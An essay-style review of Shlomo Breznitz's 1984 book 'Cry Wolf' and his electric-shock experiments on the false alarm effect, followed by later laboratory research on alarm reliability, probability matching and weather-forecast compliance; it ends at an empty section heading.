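# Shlomo Breznitz's "Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms" (1984) and its experiments

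## The book and its claim that false alarms cost warnings their credibility

*Cry Wolf* (1984) is a book by the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz about how false alarms affect the people who hear them. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that never comes. Breznitz argued that once people have feared a threat and seen it come to nothing, a second threat of the same kind frightens them less, and they do less to protect themselves. He called this weaker reaction the false alarm effect. His evidence came from laboratory experiments in which volunteers waited for an electric shock, but his subject was warning systems in general, including those meant to detect an enemy attack.

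Later writers have blurred the distinctions between three terms. Major and Atwood, in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"*, remark that people often use the two terms in that title interchangeably. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, treats Breznitz's effect as the same thing as warning fatigue, though the term is not Breznitz's. The cry-wolf effect is the broad idea that false alarms reduce trust in warnings, or response to them. A false alarm effect can follow a single cancelled threat. Warning fatigue is a decline in attention after many warnings over months or years, whether or not each one was false.

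### From waiting for a shock to a book about warnings

Breznitz studied stress. Born in Bratislava in 1936, he survived the Holocaust hidden in a Catholic orphanage, reached Israel in 1949 and earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1965. He advised the Israeli Air Force on stress from 1969 to 1971, and in 1979 became founding director of a center for the study of psychological stress at the University of Haifa. He was also the university's rector and president, and served briefly in the Israeli parliament. He died in April 2026. In an interview with Lesná (*We need friends*, 2007), he remarked with a smile that Israel was the best laboratory in the world for studying stress.

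The work behind the book began with a narrower question, how fear changes while a person waits for something unpleasant and unavoidable. Breznitz's 1967 paper "Incubation of Threat" examined how that fear is affected by the length of the wait and by an earlier false alarm. Four years later Hess and Breznitz, in *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock* (1971), wrote that fear usually follows a U shape: it rises sharply when the threat is new, falls, then rises again as the moment approaches. They had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock and gave half of them a second stressful task, which ended thirty seconds before the shock was due. Those people relaxed when the task ended, and their heart rates showed less fear of the shock than those of the people who had only waited. The experiment did not include a cancelled threat, but relief at the end of one stress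 had lowered the reaction to another that was approaching, which is close to what Breznitz would later claim for false alarms.

Stone and Borkovec's *The paradoxical effect of brief CS exposure on analogue phobic subjects* cites the 1967 paper in support of "incubation", the theory that fear can grow by itself when a person keeps meeting a reminder of danger and nothing bad happens. Incubation is compatible with a false alarm effect, though they sound like opposites, if fear grows while the threat still stands and drops once somebody cancels it. Much of Breznitz's argument depends on that cancellation.

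A research report on the frequency and pacing of warnings followed in 1972, for the Ford Foundation. The next three, for the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences in 1973 and 1974, covered early versus late cancellation, the probability of the threat, and the avoidance of pain. Two more for the institute in 1978 covered training and performance.

Most of these subjects reappear among the fifteen chapters of the 1984 book. The first three introduce warning systems, the false alarm effect, and a distinction between "naive" and "cynical" dangers, and the fourth explains the research method. Chapters 5 to 10 each cover one influence: the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, the chance to protect oneself, time pressure, explanations for the false alarm, and training. Separate chapters cover personality differences and the "three systems" view of fear,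 which holds that bodily arousal, behavior and the feelings people report need not change together. After a chapter on clinical and theoretical issues, Breznitz ends with a theory of credibility and a chapter of practical implications.

Breznitz chose to work in the laboratory because he judged the effect "too complicated a phenomenon to be studied in its natural environment" (quoted by Mackie). A town under a flood warning differs from the next town in many ways, and a researcher cannot send a false alarm to half of a town to see what happens. Anything the book implies about towns is therefore extrapolated from experiments on people attached to electrodes.

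### How a cancelled threat weakens the next warning

The book's claim depends on a series of steps, any of which could fail. People hear a warning that harm is coming and become afraid. When they learn that the threat is off, their fear drops. Warnings lose credibility because of how people interpret the episode afterwards. They were frightened for nothing, and as such experiences accumulate, they come to see later warnings as "benign", in the book's word. They believe the next similar warning less, so they fear it less and have less reason to act.

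People may discount a warning after a false alarm simply because the last alarm was wrong, so this one may be wrong too. Mackie reads Breznitz as offering a more emotional explanation. People cannot stay vigilant about their own safety indefinitely, because anticipating harm is stressful, and deciding that an alarm means little is one way of coping with the strain. People who are only keeping track of past errors should disregard a false alarm once they learn that it had a special cause unlikely to recur, but those who have found relief in disbelief may not want to give it up. Breznitz found that explanations did not restore credibility, which fits the emotional account more easily.

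People who have responded to a false alarm can also feel foolish for having believed it, and they presume that their preparations were wasted. Mackie credits this observation to Breznitz in both a thesis and a later briefing note, *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023). Mackie adds that some people in New Zealand took the early warnings of H5N1 avian influenza seriously and were ridiculed by others in their social networks when the threat turned out smaller than first predicted. Because this embarrassment works separately from belief, a person may think a second warning is quite likely to be true and still wait to see what the neighbors do. Protective behavior could therefore fall further than credibility does.

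The book's argument depends on credibility, meaning how far the person warned believes that the danger will come. Breznitz described it as "a function of the ratio of recent true alarms to recent false alarms". This is more a rule of thumb than a formula, since it does not specify how steeply belief falls as the ratio worsens, or how much people believe a warning system with no history. It does imply that old successes stop counting, because only recent alarms enter the ratio. It also implies that a true alarm restores credibility lost to false ones, so credibility should hold up best where the danger comes often.

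If people judge warnings by recent experience, credibility should be hardest to maintain for warnings of rare disasters. Victoria, in southeastern Australia, had 26 years between the Ash Wednesday fires, which killed 47 people there, and the comparable Black Saturday fires of 2009, which killed 173. According to Mackie, the warnings returned every year in between. A resident in 2008 would therefore have had almost no recent example of a warning that came true, however sound the warnings were.

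### Why missing fewer dangers means more false alarms

Even if false alarms do such damage, they are hard to reduce because warning signs are ambiguous. Anyone who sets an alarm has to choose between risking more false alarms and missing more real threats.

An invented river town has 1,000 ordinary days and 20 flood days. Its river gauge usually reads higher before a flood, but it also reads high on some ordinary days, and some floods follow modest readings. If the town sets its alarm level low, the siren sounds before 18 of the 20 floods and on 100 ordinary days. Of these 118 alarms, 100 are false, so the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that turn out false) is 85 percent. If the town raises the level, the false alarms might fall to 5, but the siren would sound before only 10 floods. One alarm in three would then be false, and 10 floods would arrive without warning. A better gauge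 could reduce both false alarms and missed floods, but changing the alarm level on the same gauge reduces one only by increasing the other.

Designers of safety systems mostly prefer the low setting, since a missed flood can drown people and a false alarm wastes an afternoon. Breznitz argues that a false alarm also makes later warnings less credible. At the low setting, the town hears 18 true alarms and 100 false ones, compared with 10 true and 5 false at the high setting. By his rule, the sensitive siren should be much less credible than the strict one. If everyone acts on the strict siren, the sensitive one protects more people only if more than 10 in 18 of them, about 56 percent, respond to it. So even if Breznitz is right that response falls, a town needs to know how far it falls before choosing an alarm level.

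*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an intelligence analyst who can alert a decision maker now or wait for more information. Waiting helps to prevent false alarms but leaves the defenders less time to prepare.

Worry about credibility can also change what officials do, regardless of its effect on the public. In August 1983, as Hurricane Alicia approached the Texas coast, officials who had earlier ordered evacuations that proved unnecessary decided against recommending one. Mackie relates that they feared people would accuse them of being wrong again. The earlier false alarms had in effect raised the threshold for recommending an evacuation.

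### Naive and cynical dangers

Breznitz divided dangers by whether they respond to the defense. A naive danger, such as a hurricane, is unaffected by the warning system. Its course and timing do not depend on whether people have evacuated or stopped heeding warnings. A cynical danger, such as a surprise attack, comes from an opponent who can study the warning system and exploit it.

The book's front matter includes a passage from the military writer Liddell Hart that describes an ancient, cynical use of false alarms. Alexander the Great, facing the army of King Porus, repeatedly had his cavalry march noisily back and forth. The noise kept Porus on edge at first, but repetition dulled his reaction, as Alexander intended.

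Breznitz called false alarms "powerful offensive weapons", and he did not mean only deliberate tricks. He argued that people stop preparing after a few false alarms, so a real attack or a real storm surprises them and can do nearly as much harm as if no one had announced it. He observed that false alarms would be entirely harmless without an intelligent mind to take note of them.

The distinction between a natural hazard and an opponent still affects how much harm a given loss of credibility does. A storm's timing doesn't depend on whether the public is skeptical of warnings, but an opponent can create that skepticism first and then choose when to attack. Feints may also be cheap for the attacker, while every mobilization costs the defender money and tries the troops' patience.

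The fable behind the book's title illustrates a further problem for a defender facing a cynical danger. Mackie gives two versions of it. In the familiar one, the boy is lying. In the other, he really does see a wolf, but the villagers make so much noise running to help that they scare it off before they see it. After this happens several times, they conclude that there is no wolf. The boy's warnings were all correct, but the villagers' response made them look false. Similarly, an army that deters an attack by mobilizing cannot prove afterwards that the alarm was justified. False alarms are therefore harder to count for cynical dangers than for storms, and a commander who relaxes the watch because there have been many may be removing what deterred the attacks.

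### Defense against false alarms

The title of Breznitz's last chapter, "Defense Against False Alarms", reflects his view that false alarms are "a major threat in their own right" wherever people issue or receive warnings. A warning system must therefore guard against its own false alarms as well as the danger, and a planner who counts only missed dangers leaves out part of the harm.

If false alarms do their harm through human memory, one remedy is to automate the response. An automatic floodgate closes on the hundredth alarm exactly as it did on the first. Automation does not help when people have to evacuate. Breznitz also found that false alarms had a larger effect the more the new threat resembled the cancelled one, which suggests that a warning should keep more of its force if people can tell it apart from the last one that failed.

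Another approach is to change what counts as a false alarm. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist whom Mackie quotes, compares a warning to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because the house did not burn down. On this view, a forecast of a 30 percent chance of flooding is not wrong if the river doesn't flood, and people who understood this would have little reason to feel fooled. *False Alarms and Near Misses* therefore recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning. Breznitz's account of coping, however, gives some reason to doubt that frightened people would interpret probabilities this way.

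The same note advises agencies to explain why a false alarm happened, on the grounds that people who understand the reason will usually respond just as readily the next time. Breznitz had already tried giving his volunteers new information about why the threat had been cancelled, but their belief in the next one did not recover.

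## The electric-shock experiments

In the basic form of Breznitz's experiment, an experimenter told a volunteer that a strong and unavoidable electric shock would come at a stated time. The volunteer watched a clock and waited while instruments recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. The experimenter then cancelled the threat, and later threatened the same volunteer again to measure how much the false alarm had weakened the fear reaction.

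In the laboratory, Breznitz could decide who got a false alarm and keep everything else the same, which he could not have done in a town. The volunteers could all see the clock and knew how long they had until the shock, so differences in fear did not come from different guesses about the timing. None of them had felt the shock beforehand, so nobody was relying on memory of how much it hurt.

Using an unfamiliar shock has a drawback, though. A volunteer whose first shock never arrives may begin to suspect that the experimenters never planned to give one and only wanted to watch people wait, whereas someone who has been through a false hurricane warning still knows that hurricanes exist. That suspicion would reduce fear of the second threat, and could make a single false alarm look more damaging than it would be outside the laboratory.

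### The pilot candidates of 1971

The 1971 experiment by Hess and Breznitz used the same kind of wait but had no false alarm. They randomly divided 96 volunteers, all recruits who were strong candidates for pilot training, into two groups of 48. Each recruit sat alone in a soundproof room, facing a clock and talking to the experimenters over an intercom. A sensor on the thumb measured the pulse, and electrodes on the back of the same hand would deliver a shock of roughly 100 volts for about a thousandth of a second.

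After two minutes of baseline recording, the experimenters told the recruits that this was a test of behavior under stress and that a strong shock would come exactly six minutes after a starting signal. One group only watched the clock. The other group also had to search a page of random numbers for every occurrence of a particular number, as fast as possible, from minute 4 until thirty seconds before the shock. The search was stressful because the recruits believed it counted toward their selection as pilots.

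Hess and Breznitz compared each recruit's heart rate at five and a half minutes, when the task ended, with the rate in the last ten seconds before the shock. They also compared the two groups' heart rates during those ten seconds, leaving out five recruits who fell on the median.

| | Shock only | Task, then shock |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate rose toward the shock | 36 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Heart rate above the overall median in the last ten seconds | 31 of 47 | 14 of 44 |

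Both differences are statistically significant (p < .001 for the first and p < .01 for the second). But hurrying through a test raises the heart rate, so the fall in the first comparison may only mean that the recruits had stopped working. The second comparison avoids this problem by using the level each group reached, but it is only valid if the groups started with similar heart rates. The paper doesn't compare their baselines, and it plots the shock-only group's averages on a scale that goes up to 114 beats a minute and the task group's on one that goes up to about 106, so the task group may have had slower hearts from the start.

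A third result is more convincing. In the final thirty seconds, the task group's average heart rate was lower than at any earlier point in the test, including the minutes before the task began. Neither the end of the work nor a difference between the groups explains this. Getting used to the room does not explain it either, because the recruits who only waited had been there just as long and their heart rates were rising.

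Hess and Breznitz had largely not expected this. Their tentative explanation was that even future dangers look less threatening while people are relaxing, as distinct from when they are already relaxed. They also suggested that the bodily feeling of calming down might add to a person's confidence, and called for direct tests of both ideas.

The relief may not last long. In an unpublished 1970 master's thesis, Eshel ended the stressful task sixty seconds before the shock instead of thirty. Heart rates fell and then rose again before the shock. Hess and Breznitz suggested that thirty seconds was long enough for heart rates to fall but not to rise again.

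The pilot candidates' hearts slowed as the shock approached, even though they had no new reason to doubt that it was coming. In a false alarm experiment, the cancellation also brings relief, so volunteers may react more calmly to the second threat without believing it less.

### Pacing, probability and similarity

Breznitz began the book's experiments with the pacing of warnings. In an earlier report on pacing, he had varied the number and spacing of warnings and measured people's fear reaction to the threatened event. In another report, he varied whether the threat was canceled early or late in the wait and measured fear of a second, similar threat. Later summaries of the book give the direction of several results but no sample sizes or effect sizes, and they omit the results on pacing.

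The timing of the cancellation could help to separate the effects of relief and disbelief. If fear follows a U shape during the wait, people are less afraid in the middle than near either end and have less to be relieved of, so relief should weaken their next reaction least when the cancellation comes halfway through. Disbelief need not follow the same curve. People might forgive an early cancellation as a prompt correction and resent a late one, in which case disbelief would weaken the next reaction more the longer they had waited.

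The next experiments varied the stated probability of the shock. More likely threats frightened people more, and cancelling them produced a larger false alarm effect. This is a problem for anyone who issues warnings, because the warnings given with the most confidence lose the most credibility when they prove false.

A calculation shows why belief could behave this way. Suppose a volunteer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the experimenter is bluffing and will never give a shock. An honest experimenter who announces a 90 percent chance of a shock gives one nine times in ten, so the volunteer first expects a shock with a probability of 45 percent. When no shock comes, the volunteer's estimate of the probability that the experimenter is honest drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent, and the expected probability of a shock after a second identical threat drops to about 8 percent.

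If the experimenter had instead announced a 30 percent chance, the volunteer's expectation would have started at 15 percent and fallen only to about 12 percent, because even an honest experimenter would often give no shock. In general, if the announced probability is *p*, the expectation falls from *p*/2 to *p*(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). The numbers are invented, but they show that a person who reasons carefully from the evidence can lose more faith in a confident warning than in a cautious one.

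Breznitz's theory of credibility predicts the probability result, but the result does not rule out two other explanations. Relief would produce the same pattern, because a likelier shock causes more fear and cancelling it therefore brings more relief. A strong fear reaction can also drop by more than a weak one.

Breznitz found that false alarms had a larger effect when the two threats were alike. This would make sense if people are judging the warning, since a similar threat seems to come from the same unreliable source, while people may judge a different one afresh. But habituation, in which people get used to things they meet repeatedly, also depends on similarity, so it could explain the finding too.

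Averill, Malmstrom and colleagues (1972), in *Habituation to Complex Emotional Stimuli*, showed people a film scene of an accident twenty times in each of three sessions, and ended each session with the complete film. Viewers became much less distressed by the accident they had already seen, and their skin conductance and, to a lesser extent, their heart rates showed the same change. Similar accidents elsewhere in the film affected them almost as strongly as before. Viewers' reactions to the repeated scene weakened even though it was not a warning they could stop believing.

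Sixty viewings involve far more exposure than one cancelled shock, but habituation this specific to one stimulus might help to test Breznitz's claim. If a false alarm also weakened the reaction to a recognizably different threat, lost credibility would be a better explanation than habituation. The test would need threats with several degrees of similarity to the first, and a comparison group that spent just as long in the room without a false alarm.

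### Giving volunteers something to do

In the experiments so far, the volunteers could only wait for the shock. Breznitz next let them act to protect themselves. The wait now had three stages, which he called Warnings A, B and C, and volunteers could act at any point during these three minutes. He reported false alarm effects on both protective behavior and fear, with the cancelled threat making people less inclined to act as well as calmer.

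Most of the people who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began, although they had time to wait for B or C and see whether the threat became more serious. Breznitz thought this timing might explain how fear and protective behavior were related. If people make up their minds in the first few seconds, fear that builds later has little chance to change what they do.

The next experiment, described in the chapter "It's Now or Never", therefore put the decision under time pressure. Breznitz kept the basic procedure and used the instructions to control when volunteers had to decide. He wanted to "desynchronize" the two effects, that is, to see whether a false alarm could change fear without changing protective behavior by the same amount, or the reverse. Later summaries give no separate result for this experiment.

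If volunteers could choose only once, at the start, they would have to rely on what they already thought of the warning. If they had more time, the approaching shock could persuade them to act. A false alarm might then reduce early action more than later action, and some people who ignored Warning A would still act during C. This matters for warning systems that escalate in stages, because their designers may be counting on the later stages to persuade people who ignored the first.

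### Explaining the false alarm

When Breznitz explained the cancellation to his volunteers, he cited information that had not been available when he issued the threat. Later summaries report that these explanations failed to restore credibility but, as with the results on probability and similarity, don't give the size of the effect. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations had no effect or made up a little of the loss.

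The explanation for the first failure came from the same people who had issued the false alarm, so a volunteer who no longer trusted them had little reason to believe it. If a volunteer did believe that a wire had been loose and was now fixed, the first failure should have done little to make the second threat less credible. An explanation from somebody else might have worked better, as might proof that the equipment could deliver a shock.

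Relief could also explain the failure, since the end of a threat is no less of a relief when people learn that a loose wire caused it. Breznitz measured the false alarm effect by heart rate and skin conductance, so an explanation could in principle have restored some belief without restoring the fear.

### Performance, training and personality

In real emergencies people often have work to do while they wait. A radar operator, for example, has to keep watching the screen after a warning, and may need to decide whether to take shelter while still doing the job. Breznitz devoted a separate chapter to experiments that added task performance and training to the study of protective behavior. One of his related army reports examined training in systematic and unsystematic visual search, a task similar to scanning pages of numbers, as the pilot candidates had done.

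The later summaries do not record how training affected the false alarm effect, but adding a task makes the fear reaction harder to interpret in any case. The 1971 experiment had shown that the end of a stressful task can itself lower the heart rate. If trained people find the task less stressful, they will feel less relief when it stops. A difference in fear between trained and untrained volunteers could therefore come from the task alone, even if both groups believed the warning equally.

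Breznitz deliberately left personality until last because he wanted to establish what false alarms do to people in general before asking who is more susceptible. He followed the psychologist Richard Lazarus in holding that individual differences matter less as a situation becomes more demanding, and he thought the strong and reliable effects he had found by then vindicated this order. He also expected both personality and social norms to influence how susceptible a person is to the false alarm effect.

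Threatening people with intense pain is a sensible way to find an effect, but it limits what the experiments imply about everyday warnings. If such a threat makes people react alike, their reactions to a mild warning, such as one about heavy rain, should vary much more. Reactions varied even under the threat of a shock. Among the 48 pilot candidates who only waited, 12 had hearts that slowed toward the end, against the general trend, and among the 48 who did the task, 8 had hearts that sped up.

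### Whether calmer volunteers believed the threat less

Breznitz's theory is about how credible people find a warning, which electrodes cannot measure. Inferring a loss of credibility from a slower heart rate requires two assumptions, both of which have problems: that the heart slows because the person is less afraid, and that the person is less afraid because the danger seems less likely.

When people expect harm, their hearts can speed up or slow down. In *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing*, Koppold (2026) describes mixed findings on human freezing, the still and watchful state in which the heart slows. Some researchers have found slowing under threat, some have found it before a signal of either threat or safety appeared, and others have found that the heart speeds up while people await a threat. Koppold suggests that differences in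 task design may explain these results. A slow heart can therefore be a sign of calm or of very close attention to what comes next.

Hess and Breznitz knew of a version of this problem. Other researchers had found that the heart slows in the last two or three seconds before a predictable shock. Hess and Breznitz argued that their effect was different because it lasted much longer and came from the stress that had just ended, while the brief slowing came from the approaching shock. Their equipment did not record the intervals between heartbeats, so they could not measure the brief slowing separately. They also could not score the reaction to the shock itself, which might have shown whether the relaxed recruits were caught off guard.

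Skin conductance is better evidence of arousal than of fear, because it rises under the threat of a shock but also when people are getting ready to press a button quickly. Different ways of scoring it can also disagree. Seal, in *Psychophysiological Correlates of Coping and Cognitive Styles in Children*, repeatedly threatened children with a shock and found that the background level of skin conductance settled back toward its resting value while another measure showed increasing arousal. Whether the children appeared to be getting used to the threat therefore depended on which measure was used.

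Even if the volunteers really were less afraid, they might still have expected the shock. In a later chapter, Breznitz distinguished fear of danger from fear of fear, and applied this to anxious and phobic patients. A volunteer who has sat through one frightening wait has learned that the waiting is bearable, so the second wait may be easier even if the volunteer is just as sure that the shock is coming.

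The results on protective behavior are better evidence, because people who protect themselves less have changed what they do as well as how their bodies react. They count against the idea that false alarms affect only the pulse. They do not settle whether belief has changed, and a standard way of describing the choice shows why. A person has reason to act when

probability of harm × how bad the harm seems > cost of acting.

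Lost credibility lowers the first term. The relief that Hess and Breznitz described lowers the second, since they thought future dangers look less threatening to someone who is relaxing. Either change could lead someone to do nothing instead of acting. The habit of deciding as soon as Warning A began makes matters worse, because if the second threat followed closely, relief from the cancelled one would be freshest at that moment.

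A longer gap between the threats would help distinguish relief from doubt about the experimenter. In Eshel's experiment, heart rate was rising again within a minute, although the approaching shock may have pushed it up before the relief had worn off. Doubt should last longer than that. If volunteers who had rested for an hour or a day after the false alarm still protected themselves less, relief would be a weak explanation.

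It would also help to ask volunteers, before the clock started, how likely they thought the second shock was, or to have them bet small sums on it. If their estimates fell after a false alarm, and those with the lowest estimates were also the least willing to protect themselves, the evidence that false alarms reduce credibility would no longer depend on heart rate.

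## Later laboratory research on alarms and forecasts

In the 1990s, researchers who study how people work with machines took up the idea of crying wolf. An operator in a cockpit or control room hears many alarms, and the practical question is whether and how quickly the operator responds. These researchers therefore counted and timed responses, whereas Breznitz had recorded heart rate and sweating.

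In the doctoral dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tried to show that the effect existed for alarms and to measure its size. Alarms went off while 138 students worked on demanding computer tasks, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and matching sounds from airliner cockpits. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly, and the reliability of the alarms also affected responses.

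This design avoids one problem with the shock experiments. Students don't go through a long, frightening wait before a false light on a screen, so relief is unlikely to be why they ignore the next one. But a student who has seen dozens of alarms has learned roughly how often they are true, which is different from having one frightening threat cancelled. Response rates measure how people act on an unreliable signal, but they don't establish whether a false alarm makes anyone less afraid.

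### Matching responses to the odds

The results also appeared in a journal article by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10 percent responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

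Matching produces more errors than the best simple strategy. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true and a student who cannot tell which ones responds to 75 percent of them. The student correctly responds to 56.25 percent of all alarms (0.75 × 0.75) and correctly ignores 6.25 percent (0.25 × 0.25), for a total of 62.5 percent correct. Responding to every alarm would be correct 75 percent of the time.

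| Share of alarms that are true | Right if always responding | Right if never responding | Right if matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |

A low response rate can be correct when few alarms are true. People who match their response rate to the share of true alarms ignore some they should answer when 75 percent are true, and answer more than they should when 25 percent are true, at least if missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one.

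More people chose the better strategy in the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they did arithmetic to order supplies and had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container that an alarm flagged as faulty. They practiced with feedback and then saw the alarm's actual record. Where 70 or 90 percent of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to almost all of them. Where half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90 percent of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to almost all. Knowing the odds may have made the all-or-nothing strategies easier to find than in Bliss's experiment.

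Manzey and colleagues gave every group the same detector, which caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. They changed only how many containers were faulty. When about 5 percent were faulty, one alarm in ten was true, and when about 82 percent were faulty, nine in ten were. An operator can therefore come to distrust an alarm just because the danger is rare, even if the equipment works as well as it does elsewhere.

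### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Counting right answers treats a wasted response and a missed danger as equally bad. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to judge the value of forecasts, allows the two to differ. Under this rule, a person should respond when the probability of danger times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of responding. A volunteer deciding whether to guard against a shock makes the same comparison.

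If responding costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid, people should respond whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10 percent. When alarms are indistinguishable, the same answer applies to all of them, so matching never does better than the better of responding to every alarm and responding to none.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to the fable. When six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf that eats three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of his warnings might then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67 percent of his warnings were false, which means they refused to spend $60 for a one-in-three chance of saving $600, an expected saving of $200.

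Since real people may behave like the villagers, Roulston and Smith asked where a forecaster should set the warning threshold if false alarms reduce compliance. In their simplest case, forecasts of every probability are equally common and the share of people who comply equals the threshold, *w*. Everyone obeys warnings that come only when danger is certain, and nobody obeys warnings that come every day. If responding costs almost nothing, the average loss that warnings prevent is proportional to

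*w* × (1 − *w*²)/2.

The first factor is compliance, and the second is the amount of danger on days with a warning. Raising the threshold increases compliance but leaves more dangerous days without a warning. The product is greatest at a threshold of *w* = 1/√3, or about 58 percent, whereas the cost-loss rule alone would put the threshold near zero. The UK Met Office was using 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather.

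The similarity is weak evidence that 60 percent was right, because Roulston and Smith chose their compliance formula for simplicity and had not measured it. They also varied how strongly people react to false alarms. When responding cost 1 percent of the loss, dangers were fairly common and the public was mildly intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold from 1 to about 30 percent cut expected costs by more than half. When dangers were rare and the public was very intolerant, the best threshold saved less than 5 percent, because such a public obeys only near-certain forecasts, which are hardly ever issued for rare dangers. A higher threshold therefore helps least with the rare disasters whose warnings have the most trouble staying credible.

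### Letting people check the alarm

Breznitz tried to restore credibility by explaining a false alarm afterwards. Manzey and colleagues instead let people check whether an alarm was true before responding. In their second experiment, 80 students could open a heat image of the container, which always correctly showed whether the alarm was true but took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic.

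The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where nine alarms in ten were false, no student ignored more than 90 percent of them, and most students checked nearly every one. Students in that group made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms. In the group where nine alarms in ten were true, the figure was 87 percent, because students often trusted the alarm without checking.

To be this accurate, they checked more than the scoring justified. A right decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each supply order earned 1.5. When only one alarm in ten was true, ignoring an alarm earned 1.6 points on average, and checking added 0.4. But students in the first experiment completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block when half or fewer of the alarms were true, so eight seconds of work on orders was worth a little over one point. The students seemed to mind missing a fault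 more than reworking a good container, although both errors lost two points.

A third experiment, with 60 students, raised the time needed to check an alarm to about 14 seconds, and only three students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. A fourth experiment added another task instead. Students with the least reliable alarm ignored most of its warnings, and 3 of those 12 ignored more than 90 percent. The added task led students to ignore more alarms than the longer check did, so an operator who keeps checking alarms despite false ones on a quiet day may stop on a busy one.

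Air traffic controllers can also check alerts against radar. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in operational records of 495 alerts that two aircraft were on conflicting paths. Forty-five percent were false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Other differences between centers may have affected these results, but the records show that skilled people can work with many false alarms without missing the real ones.

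Some systems have far higher rates of false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that reviewers judged 313 of 315 alerts from a West African air traffic control system to be false over 11 months. Anyone who ignored them all would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. Because two of the alerts were true, the cost-loss rule still favors a quick look at the radar after each one, unless the burden of looking exceeds about 1/158 of the loss it could prevent.

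### Forecasts that give the odds

People can rarely check a forecast before they have to act, but a forecaster can tell them how likely the danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether this helps. They had 354 students act as a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. Some students also got a computer's advice on whether to salt.

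In the main comparison reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), one group received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64 percent) were false, and another received 56, of which 38 (68 percent) were false. The second group followed the advice less often, trusted it less and earned less money from its decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate and called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in noncompliance.

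Unlike the students who ignored a mostly false alarm in the chemical plant, these students had good reason to follow the advice. Even in the group with more false alarms, 32 percent of recommendations were right, so following one cost $1,000 in salt and avoided about $1,600 in penalties on average. But if both groups faced the same nights, the 11 additional recommendations cost $11,000 to follow and prevented two penalties totaling $10,000. Some loss of trust in the more cautious advice was therefore reasonable, but students could not tell which recommendations to skip.

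Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. A student who sees the probability can tell that a recommendation made at a 25 percent chance of freezing will usually turn out to be a false alarm but is still worth following. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people decided better with numerical measures of risk than with a single best guess, though not as well as they could have.

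A larger experiment suggests that people keep responding to forecast probabilities even after many false alarms. For *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) recruited 2,000 UK residents online. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, which they would lose if the weather turned extreme, and stated the most they would pay for protection. Forecasts that put the chance of extreme weather at 60 percent or more came with a warning. For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts and another saw forecasts that exaggerated the danger. In the accurate group 25 percent of warnings were false, compared with 58 percent in the other. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast.

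Those who then received a warning bid an average of 305 points after the exaggerated forecasts and 330 after the accurate ones. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the stated probability affected bids more. Someone indifferent to risk would bid 305 points to avoid a 61 percent chance of losing 500, but only 42 percent of the warnings seen by the exaggerated-forecast group had come true, which would justify a bid of about 210. Either these people were bidding extra for safety or they still gave considerable weight to a forecast that had often misled them.

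False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final bid about as much as those in the last three. This fits poorly with Breznitz's rule that credibility depends on recent alarms, although the whole experiment took about ten minutes, so even the earliest alarms were fairly recent. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also had a group whose forecasts missed many extreme seasons. Its members offered more than the group with accurate forecasts, both without a warning (202 points against 170) and with one (349 against 330). Missed dangers made people more cautious in general, while false alarms did not affect how much they offered when there was no warning.

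### Drivers' warnings and the uses of Breznitz's name

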